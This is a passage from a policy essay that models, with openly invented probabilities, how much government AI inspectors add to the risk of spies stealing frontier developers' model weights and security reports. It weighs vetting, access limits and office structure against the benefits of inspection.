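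While the developers were adding guards, the Trump administration disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort by the Justice and Commerce Departments to fight technology theft, according to IANS. The strike force had helped coordinate the case against Ding. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials had already told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies were not keeping pace with Chinese theft.

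The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force in November. Its founding memorandum, described in The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, makes it responsible for coordinating AI cases across the department, including those involving foreign states. It is not yet clear whether the task force will pursue thefts as actively as the strike force did.

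### A model with invented numbers

Suppose *n* employees can reach a developer's secrets, and each has a chance *p* of being compromised in a given year, meaning that someone recruits, coerces or tricks them into giving up those secrets. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one employee is compromised is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.1% and 500 employees have access, the chance is about 39%. If ten regulators with the same access have a higher yearly rate of 0.3%, perhaps because spies expect them to hold more useful secrets, adding them raises the chance to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ × 0.997¹⁰, or about 41%. If the developer cuts access to 50 employees, the chance is about 5% without the regulators and 8% with them. These rates are invented, so the table also shows results for lower and higher regulator rates.

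| Yearly chance for each of ten regulators | With 500 employees | With 50 employees |
|---|---|---|
| No regulators | 39.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 40.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.3% | 41.2% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 45.2% | 14.0% |

Regulators add the same risk in both columns, but they make up a larger share of the total at the careful developer because its own staff add less. With 500 employees, the model predicts an average of 0.5 compromised employees and 0.03 compromised regulators a year, so regulators account for about 6% of the total. With 50 employees, they account for 38%.

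Over ten years, the chance of at least one compromise at the careful developer would be about 39% without the regulators and 55% with them.

The 0.1% rate may be too high. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, so at that rate it would have about four compromised employees a year, while the public record contains one unproven accusation. Most cases may stay hidden, or the true rate may be much lower. If the rates for staff and regulators were both ten times lower, every probability in the table would fall sharply, but the regulators' shares of the total would still be 6% and 38%. The shares depend on how the two groups compare, which is easier to judge than either rate alone.

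The model also assumes that a compromised regulator does as much harm as a compromised employee. This would be wrong for model weights if the regulator could study a model on the developer's machines but not copy it. Suppose half of compromised employees steal the weights, but only one in 20 compromised regulators does. At the careful developer, the regulators' share of the risk to the weights then falls from 38% to about 6%. Limiting what regulators can take would reduce their share as much as going back to 500 employees with access, without the extra danger.

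For reports on a developer's security weaknesses, the assumption may instead understate the risk that regulators add. Hundreds of researchers may know how a model works, but probably few people have read a full account of how to break into the company. An inspector would be one of them, so ten regulators could add most to the existing risk by reading these reports.

### Are people compromised independently?

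The risks from individual regulators are often not independent. A spy may recruit friends and relatives. John Walker, who began spying for the Soviet Union in the 1960s while serving in the US Navy, recruited his brother, his son and a colleague. Regulators in one office also share managers, computers and a vetting system, so one failure could leave them all vulnerable.

If each regulator's yearly chance of being compromised stays the same, shared failures make an incident less likely but much worse. In the extreme case, where a spy compromises either all ten regulators or none, the yearly chance that any are compromised is 0.3% instead of about 3%.

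A shared office probably also raises the rate, because it gives an intruder another way in, as the OCC's administrative account did. If the AI regulator's computers had a separate 2% chance of a serious break-in each year, the total at the careful developer would rise from 7.7% to 9.5%. Cutting the number of regulators from ten to two would do little to reduce this extra risk.

The model also omits the fact that spies choose their targets. Suppose a foreign service can make only five serious recruitment attempts a year. If each attempt on an employee succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 9.6%. If each attempt on a regulator succeeds 4% of the time, the service will switch to regulators and its chance will rise to 18.5%. If attempts on regulators succeed only 1% of the time, the service will keep approaching employees, and regulators will add almost no risk.

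On this version, having ten regulators is only slightly safer than having 20, since the service needs only a few people to approach. The added risk depends more on whether the easiest regulator to recruit is an easier target than the easiest employee. This is an argument for applying the same high vetting standard to every official who has access, because a spy will look for anyone who was vetted less strictly.

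### One office that sees five developers

The figures so far are for regulators who inspect a single developer. If one office inspects several, the aggregation risk depends on how many officials see material from all of them. The next table compares ways to inspect five developers, again using the invented 0.3% rate.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one official is compromised | Average number of developers exposed per year |
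|---|---|---|
| Five offices of ten, each seeing one developer | 13.9% | 0.15 |
| One office of ten that sees all five | 3.0% | 0.15 |
| One office of 50 that sees all five | 13.9% | 0.70 |

On average, a small combined office exposes as many developers as five separate ones, because it has fewer incidents but each is five times as large. A large office where everyone sees everything is clearly worse.

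The small combined office might be the better choice for protecting model weights. A thief mostly wants the best model, so stealing all five is less than five times as useful as stealing one. The office is probably the worse choice for security reports, since a spy could compare them to find the weakest developer. An office holding all five developers' secrets would also attract more effort from foreign intelligence services. If that doubled the rate for its ten officials to 0.6%, the average number of developers exposed would roughly double too.

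A government can get much of the benefit of a single office without the worst of this risk by assigning most officials to one developer each. A few officials would need to see more, for example to notice that two companies rely on the same faulty supplier. Private auditors face a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the developer's premises. It also suggests that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. Summaries would reduce what people see, but someone would have to check that they left out nothing important.

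Separate teams don't help if all their reports end up on one server. METR has already worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the government would not be the first to combine developers' secrets.

### What inspection gives back

When an inspector finds a security weakness and the company fixes it, the risk from everyone else falls. In the model, ten regulators add 0.03 compromises a year. To offset this, inspections would need to reduce the risk from employees by 6% at the developer with 500 employees and by 60% at the developer with 50. A 60% reduction would be hard to achieve.

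That comparison leaves out hackers, whom better security could also stop. If outsiders have a 10% chance of breaking into the careful developer each year, an inspection that lowered this to about 7% would offset the risk regulators add, even if it had no effect on the risk from employees. If there were limits on what a regulator could take away, a smaller reduction would be enough.

The largest gain would come from persuading a careless developer to restrict access. If an inspection led a company to cut the number of people with access from 500 to 50, its yearly chance of a compromise would fall from 39% to 8%, including the risk from the inspectors. OpenAI's staff reportedly warned managers for years about wide access to its technology. An outsider with legal powers might have got a quicker response, although the company eventually acted without one.

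Inspections of AI developers have found weaknesses, but there is little evidence that they prevent theft. METR found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents, which is different from protecting model weights against a spy. Charnock and colleagues think later assessments could cover the protection of weights, and point out that on-site evaluators could test a proposed fix under realistic conditions. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover information security, but say that audits able to rule out serious deception by a developer aren't feasible yet.

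Security findings are useful only if someone acts on them, and the Office of Personnel Management did not act in time. A weakness that an inspector records but nobody repairs may be worse than one nobody has written down, because a spy could learn of it from the report. A regulator that can't order repairs should therefore be more careful about how much detail it records.

### The case that regulators add little

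The people who have access now greatly outnumber any likely group of regulators. Developers employ thousands of people and also rely on contractors, cloud companies and suppliers. Ten carefully supervised officials would add little to the risk these people already pose, so keeping the officials out would leave nearly all of it in place.

Each regulator could also pose less risk than each employee. Ding and Alfozan were not American citizens when they allegedly took secrets from Google and OpenAI respectively, so neither could normally have held the clearance that a nuclear inspector needs. The spies Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes were citizens, which weakens the argument for citizenship rules, but a full background investigation covers much more than citizenship. Charnock and colleagues add that strict cooling-off periods could make an evaluator less likely than an employee to carry secrets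 to a competitor, because employees can often move directly to a competitor.

A rival state can also get at American AI without recruiting anyone. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities through distillation. *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. Distillation reduces what an intelligence service would gain by taking the risk of recruiting an official, though the weights would still have some value to it.

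### The case that regulators are an unacceptable new target

Opponents can reply that today's poor security is a bad standard for judging the added risk. Developers are trying to shrink the group of people who can access their secrets, and in the model, regulators account for a larger share of the risk as that group shrinks. A law written now might still be in force when only a few dozen people at a developer have that access, and by then the theft of its AI models may be much more dangerous.

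A developer can also choose its employees, monitor them and remove their access the same day. It would have less control over a government official, and none over the official's email system or colleagues. The American government has lost bank examiners' email, sanctions files and the background records of millions of clearance applicants to hackers. Few private companies have a worse record. If the agencies that catch spies are also falling behind, as the former officials told Congress, adding new targets looks unwise.

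The harm from a theft would also be permanent, since dismissing a corrupt official wouldn't recover model weights that a foreign state had already copied. Even if a theft is unlikely, supporters of this view can make their case by showing that the loss would be enormous and that a government could learn most of what it needs in safer ways, such as testing models on the developer's own servers.

This argument is convincing against letting officials copy weights and against keeping a central archive of every developer's security weaknesses. It is much weaker against letting an inspector read records in a locked room at the company. That inspector could still be recruited as a spy, but would have far less information to pass on.

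### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute depends on facts that a developer or government could find out. A developer could count the people able to copy its weights or read its training code, and give the regulator the number in confidence. The first case is stronger if that number is in the hundreds, while the second deserves more weight if it is 20.

It is harder to learn whether regulators are easier to recruit than employees. Both organisations could test this by having someone pose as a conference organiser, offer staff paid trips and ask increasingly sensitive questions. The share of people who report the approach would roughly indicate how well each group resists recruiters. A real intelligence service would be more patient and skilful, but even a rough comparison would be better than the invented rates used here. Managers should tell staff in advance that such tests take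 place, or the tests may destroy the trust that makes people report things.

The risk also depends on whether developers fix what inspectors find. Inspection probably makes a developer's secrets safer overall if the developer fixes nearly everything within a few weeks. But when the same weaknesses appear in report after report, the regulator is compiling a list that spies could exploit, for very little benefit.

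Even if we knew all these facts, some disagreement would remain, because security isn't the main reason for oversight. In the model, regulators raise the yearly chance of a compromise at the careful developer by 2.8 percentage points. Their work would be worth that risk if it lowered the yearly chance of an equally harmful AI accident by more than 2.8 points. People will disagree about whether it would, because some expect unreleased models to cause disasters and others think inspectors would mostly produce paperwork.
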